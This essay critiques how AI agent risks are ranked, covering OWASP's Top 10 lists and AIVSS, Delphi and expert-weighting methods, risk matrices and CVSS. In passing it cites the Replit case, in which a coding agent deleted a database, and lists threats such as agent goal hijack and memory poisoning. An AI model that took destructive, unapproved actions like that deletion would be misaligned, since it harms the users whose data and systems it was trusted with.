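OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative has a core team of nine. Starting in February 2025, it published a taxonomy of threats to agents and several guides, and it built the Agentic Top 10 on that work. The team presented the first public draft on a one-hour video call that 184 people had signed up for on OWASP's event page.

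A public consultation followed and drew thousands of comments, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Sotiropoulos lists Airbus, JPMorgan, Microsoft and the pest-control company Rentokil among the participants. A board of 11 experts, including staff of NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, also reviewed the work.

The number of participants is unclear. OWASP (2025) credits "over 100" researchers, practitioners and companies in its press release, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of "hundreds of contributors". Both could be right, depending on whether someone who left a single comment counts.

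The draft changed before publication. The press release calls the first entry Agent Behavior Hijacking, but the published name is the narrower Agent Goal Hijack. Some reviewers may have approved only one of these versions.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but their announcement gives no real case for four of them. In his January presentation, Sotiropoulos illustrates these four with invented scenarios. In the one for Cascading Failures (ASI08), a security agent raises a false alarm and other agents shut down healthy systems in response. The scenario is plausible but doesn't show that this has happened. Another of the four, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is third on the list, so the order can't simply reflect which risks had a real case to cite.

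The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications acknowledges its contributors, and OWASP describes it on its web page as "globally peer-reviewed". But OWASP doesn't explain on that page, in the press release or in the announcement how the team chose the ten entries, including how many candidates it considered, which ones it rejected and whether anyone voted. It also doesn't say there whether ASI01 is supposed to matter more than ASI10. Reviewers can improve an entry's definition without judging where it should rank.

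### About 29 voters

For the 2026 LLM Top 10, Lambros and Wilson report that about 29 practitioners scored each of 20 candidates on importance. The working group converted each respondent's scores into ranks and took the median rank for each candidate. This vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, and incident data counted for the rest.

OWASP announced the list as the work of "hundreds of AI security experts", and according to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders also wrote that hundreds of practitioners had weighed in on what matters. Hundreds of people may well have drafted, reviewed or commented on the list, but a reader could easily assume that all of them had voted. Even if "hundreds" means only 200, there was about one voter for every seven contributors.

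The working group did not strictly follow the vote when it chose the ten risks for OWASP's list. It left out persistent memory poisoning, which respondents ranked fourth of the 20 candidates, but included misinformation, which they ranked thirteenth. The Agentic Top 10 already covers poisoned memory, which may explain the omission, though Lambros and Wilson don't give a reason.

A median from 29 people can also move a long way by chance. Suppose they rank one risk as follows:

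| Rank given | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 8th | 10th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

When the answers are sorted, the median is the fifteenth, which is 6th place. If just one of the voters who chose 6th had chosen 8th instead, the median would have been 8th.

A different group of 29 voters might also have produced a different median. If the voters are a random sample of practitioners, each is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so the number who fall below it behaves like the number of heads in 29 coin tosses. When the answers are sorted, the tenth and twentieth enclose the true median about 94 per cent of the time. Here those answers are 4th and 8th place, so we can't tell from the vote whether the risk belongs near the top of the list or in its lower half.

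The actual vote ranked some risks much more precisely than others. Lambros and Wilson give prompt injection an interval of 1st to 2nd, persistent memory poisoning 2nd to 7th, and misinformation 9th to 16th. These intervals may be too narrow because the respondents probably weren't a random sample.

### What can bias a vote

Lambros and Wilson don't give the scale or the exact wording of the question about importance. One respondent may have scored how often a risk occurs and another how little their own company has done about it, so the median may mix answers to different questions.

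Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that practitioners may favour risks they have read about recently and may anchor on last year's list. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept the first two places in 2026, which could be due to anchoring or because they are still the largest risks. The working group could test this by giving half the voters the candidates in random order, without last year's numbers, and comparing the two halves' votes.

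Respondents' jobs also matter. Security specialists work mainly on attacks, and Sotiropoulos's summary of Rogue Agents describes such agents as "compromised or malicious". That description doesn't fit his own example, the Replit deletion, which had no known attacker. A panel with more database administrators or insurers might have put more weight on accidents. Lambros and Wilson don't report the 29 respondents' occupations.

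Many of the people behind these lists also work for companies that sell security products. Keren Katz, who co-leads the Agentic Top 10, works at Tenable, and Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, works at Exabeam. Michael Bargury of Zenity sat on the review board.

Some companies use the lists in their marketing. In OWASP's 2025 press release, a director at the security company HUMAN calls the entries "the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for" and recommends its product. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains how the company's own software deals with the threats. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* includes a security firm's boast that the list cites two of its discoveries.

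Vendors pay for some of the work too. OWASP started a sponsorship programme with the 2025 LLM list and said the money would help it provide "open and neutral" resources. In September 2026 it announced four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. It promoted a directory of AI security products in the same press release.

None of this shows that a company bought or influenced a position. More likely, people who work on a threat all day sincerely come to think it is the most important one. No sales team promotes risks that customers can fix for free, for instance by giving an agent read-only access. However, Excessive Agency rose to third place in 2026, even though one of OWASP's main recommendations for it, giving agents fewer permissions, costs very little. That counts against the idea that vendors' interests determine the ranking.

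Practitioners also know things that public records don't contain. OWASP, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains the low number of prompt injection incidents by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could defend almost any risk with few recorded cases. The argument would be stronger if each voter also stated how many cases, including blocked attempts, they had personally handled in the past year.

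### Delphi and IDEA

A median also leaves out the reasons behind the votes. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts Excessive Agency's high rank, because an agent with less freedom is less able to find and repair its own security gaps. Other voters might find this convincing or see a flaw in it, but with only one round of voting, they have no chance to consider it.

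In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, a facilitator sends the same questions and definitions to every expert. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary without names, and the experts may revise their answers and reasons. The facilitator and experts repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

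Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons show when two people have understood a definition differently. But Delphi can produce false agreement if experts move towards the middle simply because most of the other answers are there. A facilitator should therefore report the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

IDEA is a modified Delphi process, named after its four steps. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 companies that let a coding agent change live data will lose some of that data in the next year because of the agent.

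1. Investigate: each expert reads the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts see the collected estimates and talk about the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) stresses that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. If half still expect 5 losses and half expect 100, the result should show both groups.

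Experts using IDEA also give each estimate in four parts, to reduce overconfidence. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how likely the true value is to fall within that range. One expert might answer 10, 50 and 20, with 60 per cent confidence. To compare experts who state different levels of confidence, analysts commonly stretch or shrink the ranges in proportion. At 90 per cent confidence, this expert's range would run from 5 to 65.

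This process takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used IDEA to estimate how AI might help criminals. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability. Covering them all required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. The researchers shortened the task by leaving out factors that were already at least 85 per cent likely without AI.

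Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the problems of cost and a shortage of people who understand both AI development and a particular field of risk. They saw some promise in using language models as simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) pursues this idea, but cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share blind spots, so using more of them may add little. Models could still help a facilitator find confusing questions before the human panel starts.

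### Weighting experts by their performance

Delphi and IDEA panels often weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", whose answers only the analysts know. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions, then asked the same experts about future prices.

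In the usual version, each expert gives three values for every seed question. The true answer should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time and above the high value 5 per cent of the time. The middle value should split the remaining 90 per cent equally. The calibration score compares these expected shares with what happened:

C = P(χ²₃ > 2q Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here q is the number of seed questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares and sᵢ are the observed ones. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows how two experts might do on ten questions.

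| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert A, with one answer moved | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 5% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle values | 45% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and high values | 45% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 5% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, because six of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine. An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but an expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets zero weight. Even if B's ranges were twice as informative as A's, A would receive more than 99 per cent of the weight.

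Some evidence suggests that the scores detect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens at a technical training institution. Teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions, for both calibration and information.

Whether weighting improves a panel's combined answer is more controversial. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights, equal weights and the single best expert in 45 studies. The 2022 paper points out that they judged the results by calibration multiplied by information, the same quantity that determines the weights. They also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which can make performance weights look better than they are.

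In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed the second problem in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 when they set and tested the weights on the same questions. The performance-weighted panels did better because they gave narrower ranges, even though they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted panels.

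Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the scores depend on too few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. With only ten questions, a single answer can change a score substantially. In the table, expert A's score falls from 0.83 to 0.31 when one true answer moves from inside A's range to below it. Weighting all experts equally avoids this source of error.

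Seed questions can also be too similar. A company could ask how many of its agents' runs last quarter triggered a permission block, how many ended in an error and how many needed human help. One busy week might raise all three numbers, so an expert who underestimated one would probably underestimate the other two. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

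For agent risks, performance weights are worth trying only with a good set of varied seed questions. Even then, an expert who estimates last quarter's errors well may be no better than the others at predicting a new kind of attack. A panel with only a few seed questions should probably keep equal weights and publish the experts' scores, so that readers can see how overconfident the panel was.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

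The largest recent exercise of this kind is a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It covers AI in general, though several of its risks concern agents. In late 2025 the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity over the next five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The highest level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

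Under business as usual, the panel put the highest expected severity on dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

The order of the top-ranked risks is uncertain. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. The estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6). The dangerous capabilities category also overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong to both categories.

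The severity scale also has a gap. Losses of $100 million to $10 billion counted as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a $50 billion loss had no obvious level. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks across the 10 per cent line, and that their figures summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

The separate estimates may also be too high when taken together. Even with mitigations, the panel gave every risk more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁴). The risks overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower, but experts who consider one risk at a time may not notice the combined chance their answers imply. Asking them directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe would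 let them check.

### What a list should disclose

Saeri and colleagues publish their definitions, intervals and data, which makes these problems easy to find. They also disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and that some panellists may have commercial or policy interests. The table compares what they made public with what OWASP and its list leaders disclosed in the accounts above.

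| | Agentic Top 10 | 2026 LLM Top 10 | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Names of leaders and reviewers; no account of a vote | About 29 practitioners, jobs not given | 272 experts, many of them named |
| Question | Not given | "Importance", without the exact wording | Chance of each level of harm in five years |
| Spread of answers | Not given | Intervals around the ranks | Intervals and public data |

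A list that claims to represent expert judgment should, at a minimum, report the number of voters, how the organisers recruited them, their jobs, and whether their employers sell products that address the risks in question. It should also include the exact question, the period it covers, and any material the voters saw. For every candidate, including rejected ones, it should show the spread of answers and explain any decision to depart from the vote.

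This would take little work. With about 29 voters and 20 candidates, the 2026 vote produced about 580 scores, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet also listed each voter's type of employer, anyone could recalculate the ranking in a few minutes, leaving out vendors' scores.

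## Scoring with ordinal scales and risk matrices

Experts who can't put a number on a risk can usually say whether it is "unlikely" or "serious". Safety engineers, governments and security teams all use risk matrices, which combine a likelihood rating and a severity rating into one priority. OWASP's scoring system for agent flaws also does arithmetic on ordinal ratings and has many of the same problems, though it isn't laid out as a matrix.

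### How a five-by-five matrix works

Suppose a company sells coding agents and wants to rank the ways they could cost its customers money. It defines five levels of likelihood and five of impact:

| Level | Likelihood (losses a year per 10,000 deployments) | Impact (cost of one loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 2 | 5 to 25 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 25 to 125 | $100,000 to $1 million |
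| 4 | 125 to 625 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | 625 to 3,125 | $10 million to $100 million |

The team lists the possible events, gives each one a level on both scales and places it in the matching cell of a grid. It then usually multiplies the two levels, so a deleted database at likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8 out of 25. The scores are grouped by colour, where green normally means the risk is acceptable, yellow means someone should watch it, and red means the company has to reduce it.

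Many matrices have only words on their axes, without the numerical ranges in this table.

### What Cox proved

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, defined risk as frequency multiplied by severity and examined how well matrices rank hazards by that product. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

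A two-by-two matrix shows why the share is so small. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. Hazards that are high on both scales are rated High, those low on both are rated Low, and the rest are rated Medium. A High hazard's risk is above 0.25 and a Low hazard's is at most 0.25, so the High hazard always carries more risk. But a Medium hazard's risk can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both of the other ratings. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, only one pair in eight consists of a High and a Low hazard, and those are the only pairs that can be ordered with certainty from their ratings.

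Hazards of very different sizes can also get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* gives the example of a matrix whose top level starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss gets the same rating as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil spill.

Cox's most serious result is that a matrix can reverse the order of risks. This happens in the same two-by-two matrix when severe hazards are rarer, with frequency always equal to 0.75 minus severity.

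| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The Low hazard carries more than twice the risk of either Medium one, and any other Low hazard would also carry more risk than any Medium one. Risk here equals severity × (0.75 − severity), which is largest when severity is 0.375 and falls as severity moves away from that value in either direction. Low hazards have severities between 0.25 and 0.5, so their risk is at least 0.125, while every Medium hazard has a risk below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets the order wrong whenever it rates one hazard Medium and another Low, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time. This is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for hazards like these.

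Agents may well produce this pattern, because they often make mistakes that waste a few minutes and rarely destroy a database. Companies also tend to put their strongest controls on the worst failures, which makes those failures even rarer.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that Cox based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the larger leak gets a worse severity rating and so a higher priority. Yet the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger leak.

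Risk matrices may misrank real hazards less often than Cox's argument suggests. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested that argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which met the condition for Cox's problem. Range compression was severe, with risks in the low category differing by a factor of 1,000. But every infection in the medium category carried more risk than every infection in the low one. They found reversals, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating, only after adding four invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Twelve infections are not enough to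 establish how often reversals happen elsewhere, and the severity values were the researchers' own judgments.

### The colours a consistent matrix can have

Cox also worked out which colourings make sense. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three requirements:

- Every hazard in a red cell must carry more risk than every hazard in a green cell.
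- A small increase in likelihood and impact must not take a hazard straight from green to red.
- Cells that cover similar amounts of risk should have the same colour, at least for red and green.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these requirements. The cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact are all green, the cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, and the other three are yellow.

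A red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Hazards with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher impact needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. Such a curve would cross the shared edge, so some green hazards above the curve would have a higher risk than some red hazards below it.

Under this colouring, the cell for a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood category has to be green. Many companies would refuse to call that risk acceptable. The proof assumes that the lowest category includes likelihoods down to zero, where even a catastrophe has almost no expected loss. The coding-agent company's scales start above zero, so it has more freedom in choosing colours, but it still can't put a red cell next to a green one.

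### Why multiplying the levels fails

The numbers 1 to 5 in a matrix are only ordinal. In the coding-agent company's scales, each step up in likelihood multiplies the rate by five, and each step up in impact multiplies the cost by ten. Three cells show what happens when the team multiplies the likelihood level by the impact level. The losses are for a customer with ten deployments and are calculated from the bottom of each range.

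| Likelihood level | Impact level | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | $1,250 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | $2,500 |

Two cells get the same score, although the loss in one is four times the loss in the other. The highest-scoring cell has half the loss of a lower-scoring cell.

When each step multiplies a quantity by a fixed amount, the team should add the levels rather than multiply them. Here an impact step counts about 1.43 times as much as a likelihood step (log 10 / log 5). Adding the likelihood level to 1.43 times the impact level gives 6.9, 7.7 and 7.3, which ranks the three correctly.

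The choice between adding and multiplying also matters when nobody has defined the steps. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the levels in his example matrix and says that multiplying would work just as well for setting priorities. But adding ranks a hazard at likelihood 5 and impact 1 above one at likelihood 2 and impact 3 (6 to 5), while multiplying ranks it below (5 to 6).

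Weights cause similar trouble. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that gives impact a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, with no reason given. The scores in the cells match a weighted sum, with 4.0 for "highly likely and catastrophic" and 3.8 for "almost certain and serious". Swapping the two weights would leave the first at 4.0 and raise the second to 4.2, reversing their order.

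Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for these problems in petroleum engineering, where several industry standards recommend matrices. According to JPT's summary, they found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They removed older papers, papers that didn't both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, and repeated examples, which left 30. Most of the papers they examined had inconsistent colours, such as a red cell with less risk than a yellow one.

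Five of the 30 numbered their levels in the opposite direction, so that 1 was the worst, which can also change the ranking. On ordinary five-point scales, a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 3 (score 9) ranks above one with likelihood 4 and impact 2 (score 8). If the team reverses both scales, the scores are still 9 and 8, but lower scores are now worse, so the second risk ranks higher. Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the boundaries between categories could change the ranking a great deal. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

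### What people understand by the words and numbers

A matrix with only words on its axes is also weak because people disagree about what the words mean. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 2009 with sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which define "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. Readers' interpretations varied widely and were often much closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions were. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

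People also find small probabilities hard to tell apart. Wall cites research suggesting that they treat anything below about 5 per cent as zero. This matters for agents because the worst failures are likely to be rare. A 4 per cent yearly chance of losing a database is 40 times as large as a 0.1 per cent chance, but both may feel like "almost never".

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. The experiments used the format of the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood level is five times the one before. In the first, 1,426 people saw information about hypothetical floods in one of three matrices or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks.

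People who saw the standard matrix answered 7.60 questions correctly on average, against 7.21 for those who saw the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw a matrix with larger cells for larger risks averaged 7.75.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, Sutherland and colleagues changed the labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The average score was 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a multiple off the axis.

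The labels seem to have affected scores more than the matrix did. People who read a paragraph with the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key averaged 10.91 correct answers, compared with 7.60 for those who saw a standard matrix and key with the 1-to-5 labels. Even the higher-scoring group answered only about 61 per cent of the questions correctly. Most participants were new to risk matrices, so experienced risk managers might do better.

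### CVSS and its critics

CVSS scores for software flaws also come from arithmetic on ordinal ratings. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses a level for each of eight properties, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much confidential data it exposes. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns a number to each level and combines the numbers in a formula.

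A flaw that anyone can exploit easily over the internet, without a password or any help from a user, gets about 3.9 points for ease of attack. If the only damage is a "high" loss of confidentiality, the formula adds 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6 points, for a total of 7.5. For a "low" loss, the formula uses 0.22 instead of 0.56, and the total is 5.3. These two values stay the same no matter how much the data are worth to the company that loses them. The eight properties also allow 2,592 combinations but at most 101 scores, so very different flaws can get the same score.

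Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have been among the main critics of CVSS. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) argued that CVSS measures technical severity, that organisations misuse it to assess risk and set priorities, and that neither theory nor data justified its formula. One of them, Art Manion, noted in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that he had contributed to CVSS and belonged to its working group.

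Some rules set pass/fail cutoffs on these scores. According to the *User Guide* for version 3.1, companies that process card payments had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. The difference between a passing 3.9 and a failing 4.0 might come only from how the formula weighs "low" against "high".

In a mailing list post titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, the security specialist Dave Aitel drew attention to an earlier paper by the institute (Aitel, 2019). Another practitioner replied on the list, blaming poor vulnerability management rather than CVSS. The reply is a fair answer to the complaint about misuse, but it doesn't justify the formula.

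CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains CVSS, had long known of some of the problems. In its history of version 2, it describes asking statisticians to review the formulas because scores clustered in a few places. Version 3.1 made no major changes to the formulas. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced them with a method based on experts' comparisons of groups of vulnerabilities. The new method addresses part of the criticism of the formula, but the scores are still ordinal.

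The critics proposed replacing scores with a decision tree (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*). An organisation answers questions such as whether attackers are already using a software flaw, and the answers lead to an action, such as fixing it immediately or at the next scheduled update. The organisation still has to judge which combinations of answers deserve urgent action, but it can see and change those judgments.

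### OWASP's score for agent flaws

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS. Its latest version is 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to 19 March 2026. The idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. OWASP calculates the score in two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

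AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors are the agent's autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. An assessor rates each factor 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

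In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a public relations agent's reference database, and the agent then leaks company information. The CVSS score is 5.8. Six factors are full, three are partial and one is absent, for a sum of 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and the final score is 8.9. OWASP rates this High, and its Critical band starts at 9.0.

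OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, that users shouldn't average them, and that differences within a band mean little. But the formula itself averages ordinal ratings of ten factors. This counts full autonomy as twice as dangerous as partial autonomy and exactly as important as full memory, though nothing shows that either is true.

Changing these values is an easy way to test how much they matter. The table shows six of OWASP's examples recalculated, first with a partial rating worth 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5, and then with autonomy and tools counting twice as much as the other factors. The scores have two decimals so that the order is visible.

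| Flaw | CVSS | AIVSS | Partial = 0.25 | Partial = 0.75 | Autonomy and tools doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.74 | 9.72 | 9.76 | 9.78 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 9.71 | 9.65 | 9.77 | 9.75 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.35 | 9.07 | 9.63 | 9.33 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.29 | 9.23 | 9.35 | 9.40 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 9.16 | 8.93 | 9.38 | 9.28 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.08 | 6.89 | 7.27 | 6.57 |

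Flaws with similar scores easily change order. Cascading failures rank above identity impersonation in OWASP's version, but below it if partial ratings are worth 0.25 or if autonomy and tools count double. Flaws with larger score differences keep their order, and goal manipulation always ranks last. Some flaws also change bands, which matters more because OWASP tells users to set priorities by band. For example, goal manipulation drops from High to Medium in two of the three tests.

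The order is fairly stable largely because it follows the CVSS scores. In OWASP's ten examples, the agent factors reverse only one pair, cascading failures and identity impersonation, and break one tie, although OWASP says they can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order. The factors could matter more when comparing agents with very different abilities, since all ten examples have a factor sum of at least 6.5.

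The formula also compresses scores into a narrow range. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, a demonstrated attack and no protection, a nearly harmless flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.3, which is High. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are Critical and three are High, so a company that follows the advice to ignore differences within bands can sort the ten flaws into only two priority levels.

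OWASP's mitigation factor has a minimum of 0.67, so it can't lower a score by more than a third, even if a control prevents 99 per cent of the expected losses. OWASP describes this minimum as provisional and plans to adjust it when it has data from real deployments.

Some of the scores are hard to defend as measures of harm. An example in which an agent at a treatment plant shuts off a city's water scores 9.2, while one in which a criminal uses a fake identity to extort a chief executive scores 9.3. OWASP would treat both as equally Critical, but most people would probably consider the first much worse.

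Experts also order the same ten risks differently. OWASP lists them by expert-assessed severity, with cascading failures third and goal manipulation last. In a December 2025 survey of contributors, goal manipulation ranked near the top and cascading failures near the bottom. The Agentic Top 10 puts its version of goal manipulation, Agent Goal Hijack, first.

AIVSS has no natural way to score the Replit deletion. Its calculation starts from the CVSS score of a vulnerability, and nobody exploited one in that case. OWASP labels the deletion rogue behaviour, which AIVSS treats as a result of other failures, not as a separate category.

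### What matrices are good for

Defenders of matrices mostly accept that the arithmetic is crude. Talbot argues that a matrix is useful because it makes a group discuss its risks, and that the discussion can be more valuable than the rating. In his example, a team first judges that someone is unlikely to slip on a leak in the office kitchen, then finds more than seven such accidents in ten years of records and raises the rating. The risk is still low, but repairing the pipe is so cheap that the company should do it anyway. A team discussing AI agents might similarly discover that nobody knows which agents can write to live data.

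When Bratvold presented the petroleum study at a conference in 2013, practitioners said matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". The results from Sutherland and colleagues give the practitioners only modest support. In the first experiment, the standard matrix was no better than text for comparing risks. In the second, which added simple questions such as how likely a given risk was, people who saw the standard matrix did somewhat better overall.

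A matrix can also help when a company has no data, which is common for new kinds of agent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. Talbot adds that it matters little which of two risks is third on a list and which is fourth if both need attention. This is reasonable for screening, but a lack of data doesn't make the ratings any more accurate. A team that can agree on "unlikely" can usually agree on a wide numerical range, and can later compare that range with what happens.

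Better definitions help in any case. Talbot recommends describing each risk by its source, the event, the asset at risk and the consequence. "Rogue agents" is too vague to rate, but a team can rate "a coding agent deletes the order database during maintenance, and the shop can't take orders for a day". The levels on the scale need to be defined just as carefully. Wolters Kluwer describes an aviation scale that puts one or two deaths in the same category as the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board.

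### When a matrix gives the right order

A matrix ranks two hazards correctly whenever one is in a higher category than the other for both likelihood and impact, as long as the raters placed both hazards correctly. This holds whatever the categories mean. In a five-by-five matrix, it applies to 100 of the 300 possible pairs of different cells.

Numerical ranges determine the order of more pairs of cells. With the coding-agent company's ranges, the lowest possible risk in one cell is at least as large as the highest possible risk in the other for 166 of the 300 pairs. Multiplying the levels happens to rank all 166 correctly, even though ordinal levels can't meaningfully be multiplied. The mistakes occur in the other 134 pairs and between hazards in the same cell.

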